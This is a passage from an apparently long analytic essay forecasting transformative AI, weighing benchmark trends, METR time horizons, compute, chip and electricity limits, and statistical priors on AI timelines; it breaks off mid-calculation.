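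Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, as Sarma and colleagues note, so no single test covers a long period. The Epoch Capabilities Index addresses this by combining many benchmarks. According to Globaia, Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models tested on several benchmarks, and gives each model one score based on all its results. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful.

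Epoch AI finds that the best score among models without reasoning training rose by 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. The best score among reasoning models, which began with OpenAI's o1-mini and o1-preview in September 2024, has risen by 14 points a year. Epoch AI fitted this faster trend to models released up to June 2026, and extending it to November gives a score of about 168, with a 90% range of 164 to 174. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 that month, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so progress was at the top of the expected range.

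The points may not represent equal steps in ability because their spacing comes from the statistical model. The speed-up may also be narrower than the index suggests. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that three of four measures of capability had accelerated, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which suits reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and is rewarded for good results. Progress on tasks that are harder to check may not have sped up as much.

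METR's time horizon has more intuitive units. Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced it by timing skilled people on software tasks and then giving the same tasks to AI models. METR (2026) describes a version with about 230 tasks, which take people anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. Each model typically tries each task eight times, and METR fits a curve to its success rate:

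$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

In this formula, $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $h$ is the model's 50% time horizon, and $\beta$ measures how sharply the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon at 80% success is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours, but the 80% horizon was a little over one hour.

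Kinniment and colleagues report that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months (about 110 days), or growing roughly tenfold a year. Public models reached up to 27 hours in November 2026 on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) gave doubling times of about 210 days over the longer run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

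The speed of this trend is more reliable than any one model's horizon. Few tasks are long enough to challenge the best systems, and the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Its estimate fell from 12 hours to about 7 when METR excluded its public tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that an error in estimating how long tasks take humans could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

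A doubling of the time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks lasting 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks lasting 30 minutes, while difficulty rises fairly steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models had already passed the easy stretch by early 2025, which makes the acceleration since then more impressive.

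Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In January 2026 Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. She explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that by March the results for Opus 4.6 had already made this guess feel much too conservative. But the 27 hours that METR reported in November is close to her original guess, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

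*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave AI agents real freelance projects and measured how often their work was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. These results are probably the best evidence that progress extends beyond automatically graded tests. Progress in mathematics has been just as fast. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI proofs.

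### The wall that people reported in 2024

In November 2024, *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of 'GPT' AI Improvements Slows* (The Information, 2024) reported that OpenAI's next large model, codenamed Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similarly disappointing results at Google and Anthropic, and many commentators concluded that scaling had stopped working.

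OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and it looked disappointing beside the company's reasoning models. The reasoning model o1, released two months earlier, had scored 142.7 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 137.6 for GPT-4.5. GPT-4.5's score was still about two points above the trend line for models without reasoning training, though this is a weak test because the line is partly fitted to GPT-4.5 itself. Larger pretraining runs were still improving models, but reasoning training had become a faster way to improve them.

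When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited much of the improvement to better pretraining and said he saw no sign of a limit. Gemini 3 Pro scored 153, about a point below the reasoning trend. In August 2025, Greenblatt judged that several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, together with much more reinforcement learning, had brought somewhat faster progress but no very large jumps. His assessment seems fair for that period.

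The episode shows how hard it is to recognise a failure while it is happening. The reports were accurate about Orion, and anyone looking only at pretraining had good reason to expect a slowdown. But the first reasoning models had come out two months before the reports.

### What reinforcement learning costs

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that progress from reinforcement learning would soon become much more expensive. He used charts that OpenAI had published with o1, showing its score on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Giving the model 100 times as much compute to think about each answer raised its score from about 20% to 80%. Using 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%, so going from 20% to 80% that way would take roughly 10,000 times as much.

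Ord combined this with earlier estimates that a thousandfold increase in thinking is worth about as much as a hundredfold increase in pretraining, which is roughly the step from one GPT generation to the next. To get the same improvement from reinforcement learning alone, a company would have to increase it by a factor of

$$(10^{3})^{2} = 10^{6}.$$

Large increases in reinforcement learning were affordable at first because it made up a tiny share of training costs. If, for illustration, it costs 1% as much as pretraining, a hundredfold increase only doubles the total cost of training, but the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by more than five. Ord thought the period when reinforcement learning could be scaled up cheaply was nearly over, and that later gains would have to come mostly from longer reasoning, which raises the cost of each use of the model.

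The calculation depends heavily on one early model and one competition. Reinforcement learning methods have also improved. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours, in which scores followed an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling as compute increased. Some changes to the method raised the ceiling, and others only helped the model approach it faster. The flattening supports Ord's argument for any fixed method, but the higher ceilings undermine a forecast that assumes the method will stay the same.

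If Ord's slopes applied to the whole industry, a slowdown should have begun to appear in 2026, but neither the index nor the time horizons show one. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also found no strong diminishing returns when it assessed Anthropic, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. So Ord was probably wrong about how soon the slowdown would come.

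He has a stronger case on the cost of reasoning. *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that on another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, Fable 5.2 took an average of 45 minutes and $26.54 per task and produced almost four times as many tokens as the median competing system. A record score that depends on this much reasoning shows what is possible, but it exaggerates what companies can afford to do routinely. That difference matters for TAI, which has to do work at roughly the cost of employing people.

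### Reliability and ordinary work

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of each question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text.

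Part of that fall is arithmetic, because a model that is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are independent, will get five answers in a row right only 86% of the time. The researchers also built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so models fail on it more often than they do on easy tasks in general. Even so, somebody needs to check the work of a model that makes simple mistakes unpredictably, and the lack of progress from extra reasoning on images is what one would expect if the models lacked a real ability.

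Data from OpenAI suggest a wider gap between benchmarks and ordinary work. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines how its own researchers use coding agents. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that, without help, the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs the models. Their 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work is therefore perhaps two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's highest figure.

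Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates a much larger gap. He converts scores on the Epoch index into time horizons and gets 26.7 hours at 80% success for the best model in September 2026. That is 133 times his central estimate for OpenAI's internal work (12 minutes) and 177 times his estimate for Google's.

This comparison is too harsh on METR. The 26.7 hours is an extrapolation, and METR's highest measurement, 27 hours, is for 50% success. If the 80% horizon is about a tenth of the 50% horizon, as it was for Opus 4.6, the measured 80% horizon would be nearer three hours and the gap would be about thirteenfold. Some tasks staff give an agent may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses.

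A constant tenfold gap wouldn't matter much to a forecast, because a factor of ten is 3.3 doublings, or one year at METR's rate. The gap matters more if it is growing, as Naam believes. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. Four months at one company is a short record, but this is the kind of evidence that would reveal a plateau that benchmarks had missed.

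Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work also shows a gap. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and research planning, and judged the results by the standards they apply to people. The leading models scored 65%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models and found that none met the standard for an employee, even though two had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index.

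Models seem particularly weak at judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is hard to apply to judgement because there may be no clear right answer, or it may take years to find out whether a research direction was good. However, Kinniment and colleagues report that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

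Current models may also lack the ability to keep learning after training. Companies normally fix a model's weights at release. The model can then keep notes, but it doesn't become more skilled through practice as an employee does. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2025) considered this a major obstacle to automating office work. To address it, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) at Google proposed a network in *Nested Learning* whose parts update at different speeds so that new knowledge doesn't overwrite the old.

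The search for such methods doesn't show that scaling has failed, since better notes and longer working memory might be enough. But METR's horizon can't settle the question, because it measures how well a model does a self-contained task, which gives little evidence of whether the model would be better at its job after six months.

### Did scaling do this, or new ideas?

Reasoning training and longer thinking were new methods, so progress since 2024 doesn't simply confirm that the older methods kept working. Epoch AI's two trends give a rough estimate of how much the new methods added. If the trend for models without reasoning training had continued, the best score in November 2026 would have been about 146. The actual best score passed that in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3. On this estimate, the older methods alone would have left AI about nineteen months behind where it is.

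The estimate is crude because companies moved money and researchers into reasoning, and might otherwise have improved pretraining faster. The timing doesn't quite fit either, since an earlier analysis by Epoch AI dated the acceleration to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The index rose by about 8 points per year before that date and 15 per year after it.

In September 2024 the reasoning trend started almost 5 points above the other trend, and by November 2026 the gap was more than 21 points. Most of the gain therefore came after reasoning was already in use, while companies were improving the details and applying far more compute to reasoning, which had given them something new to scale.

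The evidence fits two accounts about equally well. In one, deep learning needs only more compute and adjustments that engineers can be expected to find. In the other, each ingredient eventually runs out and progress depends on finding the next one in time. The accounts are the same for 2024 to 2026 but differ on what happens when the next ingredient is hard to find. To separate them, researchers would have to hold the method fixed and vary only the compute. The public series instead show progress over a period when compute and data were growing and algorithms were improving, so better algorithms could have hidden a decline in the returns to compute.

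METR, in its work at Anthropic, estimated that the pace of progress had doubled, with a range that Mowshowitz gives as 1.3 to 3 times. He reports that AI doing research probably caused most of the acceleration. He adds that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably conclude that the pace had hardly changed, apart from one jump. If METR is right, the distinction between scaling and new ideas is becoming less useful, because scaled-up systems are helping to produce the ideas.

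In 2024, reasoning training was ready when an older method began to disappoint, which is one encouraging precedent for progress if deep learning stops scaling. But reasoning training was a fairly small change. It used the same transformers, and both reinforcement learning and step-by-step prompting already existed. It is therefore weak evidence about how long researchers would need to find a new paradigm.

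### What would count as failure

Each kind of failure would leave a different pattern in these measurements.

| Kind of failure | What would show it | Record to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs run short | Training compute or data grows much more slowly and progress slows with it, while each increase still brings the usual gain | Training compute has grown about fivefold a year |
| Returns flatten | Compute keeps growing as before, but models from several developers stay below the trend for a year or more | The best score is at the top of Epoch AI's range |
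| A needed ability never appears | Scores on checkable tasks keep rising while some other skill stays poor over several generations, despite direct work on it | Judgement and visual perception are weak, but there are too few repeated measurements to call either one stuck |

A compute shortage should be the easiest problem to recognise, because outsiders can estimate how many chips companies buy and how much power they use. Flattening can be tested against Epoch AI's trend, on which the best score would reach about 182 in November 2027. If the best score were still near 174 by then, and compute had grown at its usual rate, scaling would probably have stopped working in its present form. GPT-4.5 showed that one disappointing release is not enough evidence of this. The comparison should also hold the cost per task roughly constant, because developers can hide falling returns for a while by running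 models for longer on each task.

A missing ability is much harder to establish. METR could repeat its test with each new generation of models. If its staff still found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful after three or four generations, while time horizons had grown a hundredfold, that would be strong evidence of a gap, though not proof that the gap was permanent. In October 2025, the Remote Labor Index would have looked like evidence for a missing ability, because the best agent failed 97.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, the best model was completing two fifths of them.

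## Projections in which computing power grows more slowly

In the mildest scaling failure, the methods keep working but their inputs grow more slowly. Training compute has been growing about fivefold a year, faster than the supply of chips. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that chipmakers add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If additions keep growing at that rate, growth in total capacity will also fall towards 2.5-fold a year.

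Training runs can therefore keep growing at the same pace only by using a larger share of the world's chips. In 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimated that a leading run used about 2.5% of the world's chips while it lasted. If runs kept growing fivefold a year and total chip capacity kept growing 2.5-fold, that share would double every year, reaching 25% around the start of 2029 and 100% around the start of 2031.

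### Money and chips

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts capital spending on AI chips and data centres at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle were together on course in June 2026 to invest more in the third quarter than their operations would bring in. Further growth depends increasingly on borrowing.

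Lenders have so far been willing to finance large AI computing projects. Anthropic announced $50 billion of American computing infrastructure in November 2025, when its revenue was below $9 billion a year. Investors have since committed nearly $50 billion of debt to the project, according to Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026). Broadcom, a chip supplier, guaranteed most of the loan for the computers. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without a guarantee, at 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the guaranteed debt. Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing growth, which seems right for the next year or two. But the loans depend on Anthropic's future revenue, so similar deals would be harder to arrange if progress disappointed.

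Leading developers' computing power can also grow faster than the industry's for a while. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. The two companies used perhaps 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If their computing power grows fourfold a year while the world's grows threefold, a share of 20% becomes 80% within five years. Epoch AI calculates that fourfold growth after that would require the whole industry to more than double its spending every year, even as chips get cheaper. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $8 trillion by 2030, which is feasible only if AI has already started to transform the economy.

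More money can't quickly remove the limits on chip production. An AI chip needs a processor, very fast memory and packaging that joins the two. Packaging was the scarcest of the three in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Memory then became the scarcest and will probably stay scarce through 2027. Processors were easier to get because AI used only about 11% of the most advanced manufacturing capacity in 2024 and 2025, and chip designers could outbid phone makers for more.

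*Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, estimates that AI chips use about half of the most advanced chipmaking capacity, so there is now less left to take from other customers. Once AI uses nearly all of this capacity, the supply of AI chips can grow only as fast as the manufacturer TSMC builds factories, which need lithography machines that only ASML makes. 80,000 Hours thinks that ASML at maximum production might support only 20% more chips a year from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, computing power would grow by roughly 50% a year.

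Customers also compete with researchers for these chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce it grows 3.4-fold. Such a shortage raises revenue, which pays for more chips later, but it makes experiments more expensive in the meantime.

Computing power would keep growing even if spending stopped growing. Suppose capacity has been tripling every year, annual spending then stays flat, and each dollar buys 30% more computing power every year. Ignoring chips that wear out, capacity would still grow by 87% in the first year, 60% in the second and 49% in the third, with growth eventually slowing towards 30% a year.

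### Electricity and training data

AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2025, comparable to New York State's peak demand, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The capacity of the largest site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Epoch AI and the electricity research institute EPRI forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will each draw 4 to 16 gigawatts.

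80,000 Hours estimates that AI chips will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so another tenfold increase by 2030 would take 40% or more. Building that many power stations in two years would be very difficult. But electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, and companies could afford to pay two or three times the current price. They could also divide a training run between sites. Epoch AI has outlined a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites and considers power less of a bottleneck than most people do.

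The supply of human writing is harder to expand. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* argues that text is plausibly already somewhat scarce relative to the compute available in 2026, and likely to be very scarce by 2028 to 2030. Developers can partly replace human writing by having a model attempt, say, 100,000 mathematics problems and training the next model on the correct solutions. This eases the data shortage but requires more compute. It works best where computers can check the answers, so a data shortage might not slow progress in mathematics or programming at all, while other skills fall behind.

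### Construction time

A company can rent a few hundred chips in days, but building a new chip factory takes years. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how the time from planning a project to releasing its model grows with the amount invested.

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | 6 months |
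| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power station | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new, advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to lead times. Investors are unlikely to risk a thousandfold increase all at once, so they spend in stages and check the returns before spending more. Longer lead times make them wait longer at every stage. OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute at the time, and this was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would have led to a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Epoch AI moved this date to around 2035 to allow for lead times.

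A five-year delay is hard to reproduce. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes about 1.8 tenfold increases, so adding a year for each would delay the cluster by less than two years. If each tenfold increase takes a year longer than the one before, the cluster arrives in about 2033. Epoch AI explains that the delays accumulate but doesn't show the calculation. It also at one point mentions eight months per tenfold increase instead of a year, and considers four months plausible. Some projects go much faster than the table suggests. For example, xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days.

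The slowdown hasn't yet reached the leading companies, whose spending on compute is now growing faster than the 2.2-fold rate Epoch AI started from. They have partly avoided the wait for new data centres by using existing ones, which is possible only while others have chips to spare. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, which has computing power equal to about 300,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

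### From slower compute to slower progress

The delays that Whitfill and colleagues calculated come from a model with two equations. Let $Y$ be the time horizon, $C$ the compute used for training, $E$ the compute used for experiments, and $A$ the efficiency of the algorithms. The equations are:

$$Y = F(AC), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

In the first, the time horizon depends only on effective compute, $AC$. In the second, algorithms improve faster when researchers have more compute for experiments. The constant $\lambda$ measures how much the extra compute helps, and $\beta$ measures how much harder it becomes to find new ideas as algorithms improve.

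Write $g$ for a growth rate, so that $g_Y$ is the growth rate of the time horizon. The first equation then gives

$$g_Y = \varepsilon\,(g_C + g_A),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same. Dividing the second equation by $A$ shows that $g_A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. For algorithms to improve at a steady rate, the top and bottom of this fraction must grow equally fast, so $\lambda g_E = \beta g_A$. If training and experimental compute both grow at the same rate $g$, the two results combine to give

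$$g_Y = \varepsilon\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right)g.$$

Both the time horizon and OpenAI's compute grew at roughly constant rates until 2025, so the researchers infer that $\varepsilon$ is constant. The growth rate of the time horizon is then proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, the time horizon does too. Compute has this much influence because it is used both in the training run and in the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

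If $\varepsilon$ is constant, plotting the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line for models built with the same algorithms, and the slope should be the same for different model families. The comparison of Llama and Qwen models described earlier tested this with 30 data points spread over about four orders of magnitude of compute. A single slope explained 94.9% of the variation after the correction for unbalanced training data.

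The slope was about 0.45, so a tenfold increase in training compute alone makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. A separate estimate for OpenAI puts $\lambda/\beta$ at about 0.95. Given both estimates, the time horizon should grow about 0.9 times as fast as compute, and in OpenAI's record the two grew at nearly the same rate. This agreement is encouraging because the slope came from other companies' models. However, the researchers inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores, and the test doesn't check the equation for algorithmic progress.

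With OpenAI's spending projections, the model gives a delay for month-long tasks of four years at 50% success and seven years at 80%. The delay is longer at 80% because that time horizon starts out shorter, so more of the remaining progress has to happen after compute growth has slowed.

The delays would also be longer if the trend is a curve rather than a straight line. A curve fits the data slightly better, explaining 97.2% of the variation, and it increases the delay for week-long tasks from two years to seven.

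### An example in which compute growth halves

These projections assume that compute grows fivefold a year until the end of 2028 and that its growth rate then halves, so that it grows fivefold every two years, or about 2.2-fold a year. They start from an 80% time horizon of three hours in late 2026 and count a working month as 167 hours and a working year as 2,000. The table compares the 2019–2025 trend, in which the time horizon doubled every seven months, with METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months.

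| Doubling time before 2029 | Month-long tasks, no slowdown | Month-long tasks, slowdown | Year-long tasks, no slowdown | Year-long tasks, slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 2030 | 2031 | 2032 | 2035 |
| 3.6 months | 2028 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |

The slowdown delays when AI can complete year-long tasks by more than three years on the older trend, but by about nine months on the recent one, because AI makes most of the necessary progress before 2029. The current speed of progress therefore affects these dates more than the slowdown does. METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs, so an AI that could complete a year-long one might still not be transformative.

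### Where the model may be wrong

Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute, not labour, limits research, which rules out AI speeding up its own development without more chips. They also calculate that, if human researchers matter too, halving compute growth while OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6-fold a year would reduce growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

The same estimates imply that if compute had been growing fivefold a year, the research workforce, counting AI systems, would have to grow about eightfold a year to cancel the effect of halving that growth. The number of human researchers could never grow that fast, but the number of AI agents might, since companies can copy them. However, AI agents also run on chips, so a chip shortage would limit the number of researchers as well as the number of experiments, though more efficient models would ease this.

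The faster trend of 2026 is a more immediate problem for the forecast, which depends entirely on a constant ratio between growth in the time horizon and growth in compute. The time horizon is now growing roughly twice as fast as in the period the model was fitted to, but compute growth has not sped up to match, so the ratio can't have stayed constant.

The effect of a slowdown depends on why the ratio changed. Companies may have changed it by moving compute into reinforcement learning, which started with a tiny share. 80,000 Hours reports that reinforcement learning now uses most training compute, so it can grow only as fast as the total. If this explains the change, the old ratio should return, perhaps before chips run short. If AI assistance with research caused the change, as METR's work at Anthropic suggests, progress could stay fast for some time after growth in compute slows. The evidence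 doesn't yet show which explanation is right, and both may be.

### By 2030, or much more slowly

People who expect these limits to matter often conclude that transformative AI will arrive by about 2030 or else take much longer. In the fullest version of this argument, 80,000 Hours says that AI progress comes from rapid growth in compute and in the number of researchers, and that neither can keep growing so fast for long. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and a workforce that has to double every one to three years soon runs out of qualified people. 80,000 Hours expects that between about 2028 and 2032, either AI will become good enough to pay for its own expansion and do much of the research, or progress will slow.

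By this estimate, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven. In the Whitfill model, the same progress would take 5.4 to 6.8 years if compute grew by 50% a year instead of three- to fourfold.

*Slowdown After 2028* estimates a similar date based on the size of the computer systems used for training. Between GPT-4's system in 2022 and the one planned for OpenAI in Texas in 2026, computing power increased about 160-fold, or 3.55-fold a year. Continuing at that rate would require another 160-fold increase by 2030.

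These dates are less certain than the argument implies. TSMC invested only about $150 billion over five years, and it could invest far more if AI revenue reached trillions of dollars. 80,000 Hours accepts this. Assuming no major pause in AI development, it gives very rough odds of 40% that transformative systems arrive within the next few years, 30% that they arrive later but before 2036, and 30% for everything else.

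These odds imply a hazard rate, which is the chance that something happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. Suppose the first period runs from 2027 to the end of 2029. A 40% chance over three years is then a hazard rate of

$$1 - 0.6^{1/3} \approx 16\%.$$

If TAI hasn't arrived by 2030, 60 percentage points of probability remain, and half of them fall in the next six years. Assuming a constant rate over those six years, the chance that TAI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, is $1 - 0.5^{1/6}$, or about 11%.

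80,000 Hours gives no yearly probability of TAI after 2035, but one can be estimated from compute growth. If every tenfold increase in compute has the same chance of producing TAI, an annual hazard rate of 16% when compute grows fourfold a year falls to about 5% when it grows by 50% a year, and to 3% when it grows by 30%. A hazard rate of 1% would correspond to compute growth of 8% or 9% a year.

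| Period | Hazard rate | Chance that TAI arrives in the period | Total chance by the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 16% | 40% | 40% |
| 2030–2035 | 11% | 30% | 70% |
| 2036–2100, if compute grows 30% a year | 3% | 26% | 96% |
| 2036–2100, if compute grows 8–9% a year | 1% | 14% | 84% |

The hazard rate for TAI drops less after 2030 than the slogan suggests. The drop could also be gradual, since a fall from 16% in 2030 to 7% in 2035 would fit the same odds. The larger drop comes later, but even a low rate adds up over 65 years. If TAI had not arrived by the end of 2035, a rate of 1% a year would still give it a probability of nearly a half by 2100.

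The last two rows are optimistic in one respect, because in the slowest scenario that 80,000 Hours describes, AI also remains poor at ill-defined work that lasts for months. AI would then lack an ability as well as compute, so growth in compute would be a poor guide to when transformative AI will arrive.

### How long a shortage could last

A sudden loss of compute would set developers back by less time than its size suggests. *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* allows for the possibility that an investment bubble bursts, leaving developers in 2031 with as little as a third of the compute they would otherwise have had. That would be a delay of less than a year if compute grows 3.55-fold a year, and of under three years if it grows 50% a year. A war over Taiwan would be worse, because it could destroy most of the factories that make AI chips, but 80,000 Hours thinks new factories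 in the United States could resume supply within a couple of years.

The table shows when a training run would reach each of Cotra's estimates of the compute needed for TAI if growth in compute slowed permanently. In this scenario, effective compute grows at its recent rate until the start of 2029, when it reaches about 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP in 2020 terms. Spending then stops growing for good, and cheaper chips alone increase compute by 30% a year. The table covers two cases, one in which algorithms improve with compute as in the Whitfill model and one in which they stop improving.

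| Hypothesis | FLOP needed with 2020 methods | If algorithms keep improving | If algorithms stop improving in 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 2045 | 2060 |
| Long-horizon network | 10<sup>38</sup> | 2060 | 2090 |
| Evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 2074 | After 2100 |

Without the slowdown, effective compute would reach the medium-horizon requirement in the early 2030s, so the slowdown delays this by one to three decades. If one of Cotra's hypotheses is right, her weights imply about a 72% chance that a training run would be large enough by 2060, even if algorithms stopped improving in 2029.

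The later dates depend on chips getting cheaper for a very long time. Cotra's assumed floor on chip prices would rule out the 2090 date and make 2074 doubtful. A compute shortage could therefore prevent TAI this century if the requirement is near the top of Cotra's range and both chips and algorithms stop improving. If the requirement is near the middle, a shortage could prevent TAI only if chip progress halted within the next few decades.

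## Statistical forecasts that ignore how AI works

All of Cotra's requirements could be too low, or an affordable training run could produce a system that still lacks something essential. To allow for these possibilities, a forecaster can set aside how AI works and ask how long ambitious research projects usually take, and how long AI research has already been under way. Sarma and colleagues value this approach as a check on the technical models, which may share errors. It should also be affected least if scaling fails, because it doesn't depend on deep learning succeeding.

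Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded AI research. Once a year this person hears how many people work on AI, how much compute they use, and whether they have built AGI. Davidson asked how likely this person should think AGI is. The answer is a prior, a probability to hold before looking at detailed evidence such as benchmarks or brain comparisons. His definition of AGI requires it to cost no more than employing people to do the same work, which makes it close to TAI.

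### The update rule

Davidson started from Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule for estimating the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. If you know only that it has risen on each of the last $N$ days, and before the first sunrise you considered every possible daily chance equally likely, the rule gives $(N+1)/(N+2)$. For AGI, every year so far counts as a failure, so after $n$ failed years the chance of success in the next one is $1/(n+2)$. With 64 failed years by 2020, the rule gives 1/66 for the following year and about 20% by 2036.

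Laplace's rule of succession would have given the researchers at Dartmouth an implausibly high chance of building AGI, 50% in their first year and 91% in their first ten. The result also depends on an arbitrary unit of time, because counting months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%. Davidson kept the rule's structure but let the user choose four inputs.

| Input | Meaning | Davidson's usual choice |
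|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability | The chance that the very first attempt succeeds | 1/300 for a calendar year |
| Virtual successes | How firmly to hold the starting estimate when failures come in | 1 |
| Start date | When failures begin to count as evidence | 1956 |
| Trial definition | What counts as one attempt | A year, 1% more research or 1% more compute |

If the first-trial probability is $1/N$, there are $v$ virtual successes, and $n$ trials have failed, then

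$$\text{chance that the next trial succeeds} = \frac{1}{N + n/v}.$$

A forecaster who starts with a probability of 1/100 and assumes one virtual success lowers the estimate to 1/200 after 100 failures. With ten virtual successes, the estimate falls only to 1/110, and with a tenth of one, it falls to 1/1100. Davidson thought the last two updates were unreasonable and preferred to assume between a half and one virtual success.

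The first-trial probability matters most, and he estimated it from four sets of precedents. Scientific fields took a median of 75 years to reach the 11 ambitious goals he listed, which he took to support a probability between 1/300 and 1/50. Perhaps two technologies in all of history have transformed work and society, which suggests a probability below 1/130. Scientists in 2020 were trying to build about ten transformative technologies, and a chance much above 1/100 a year for each would imply implausibly many successes. Notable mathematical conjectures had about a 1/170 chance of being solved in a given year, a rate that AI proofs have since far exceeded.

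Davidson called all these arguments weak. He settled on 1/300, with 1/1000 to 1/100 as his preferred range.

### The simplest case, brought up to date

Take a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success, a 1956 start and calendar-year trials. By the end of 2026, 70 trials have failed, so the chance for 2027 is 1/370. It falls slightly with every further failure, and the chance of success at some point from 2027 to 2100 is

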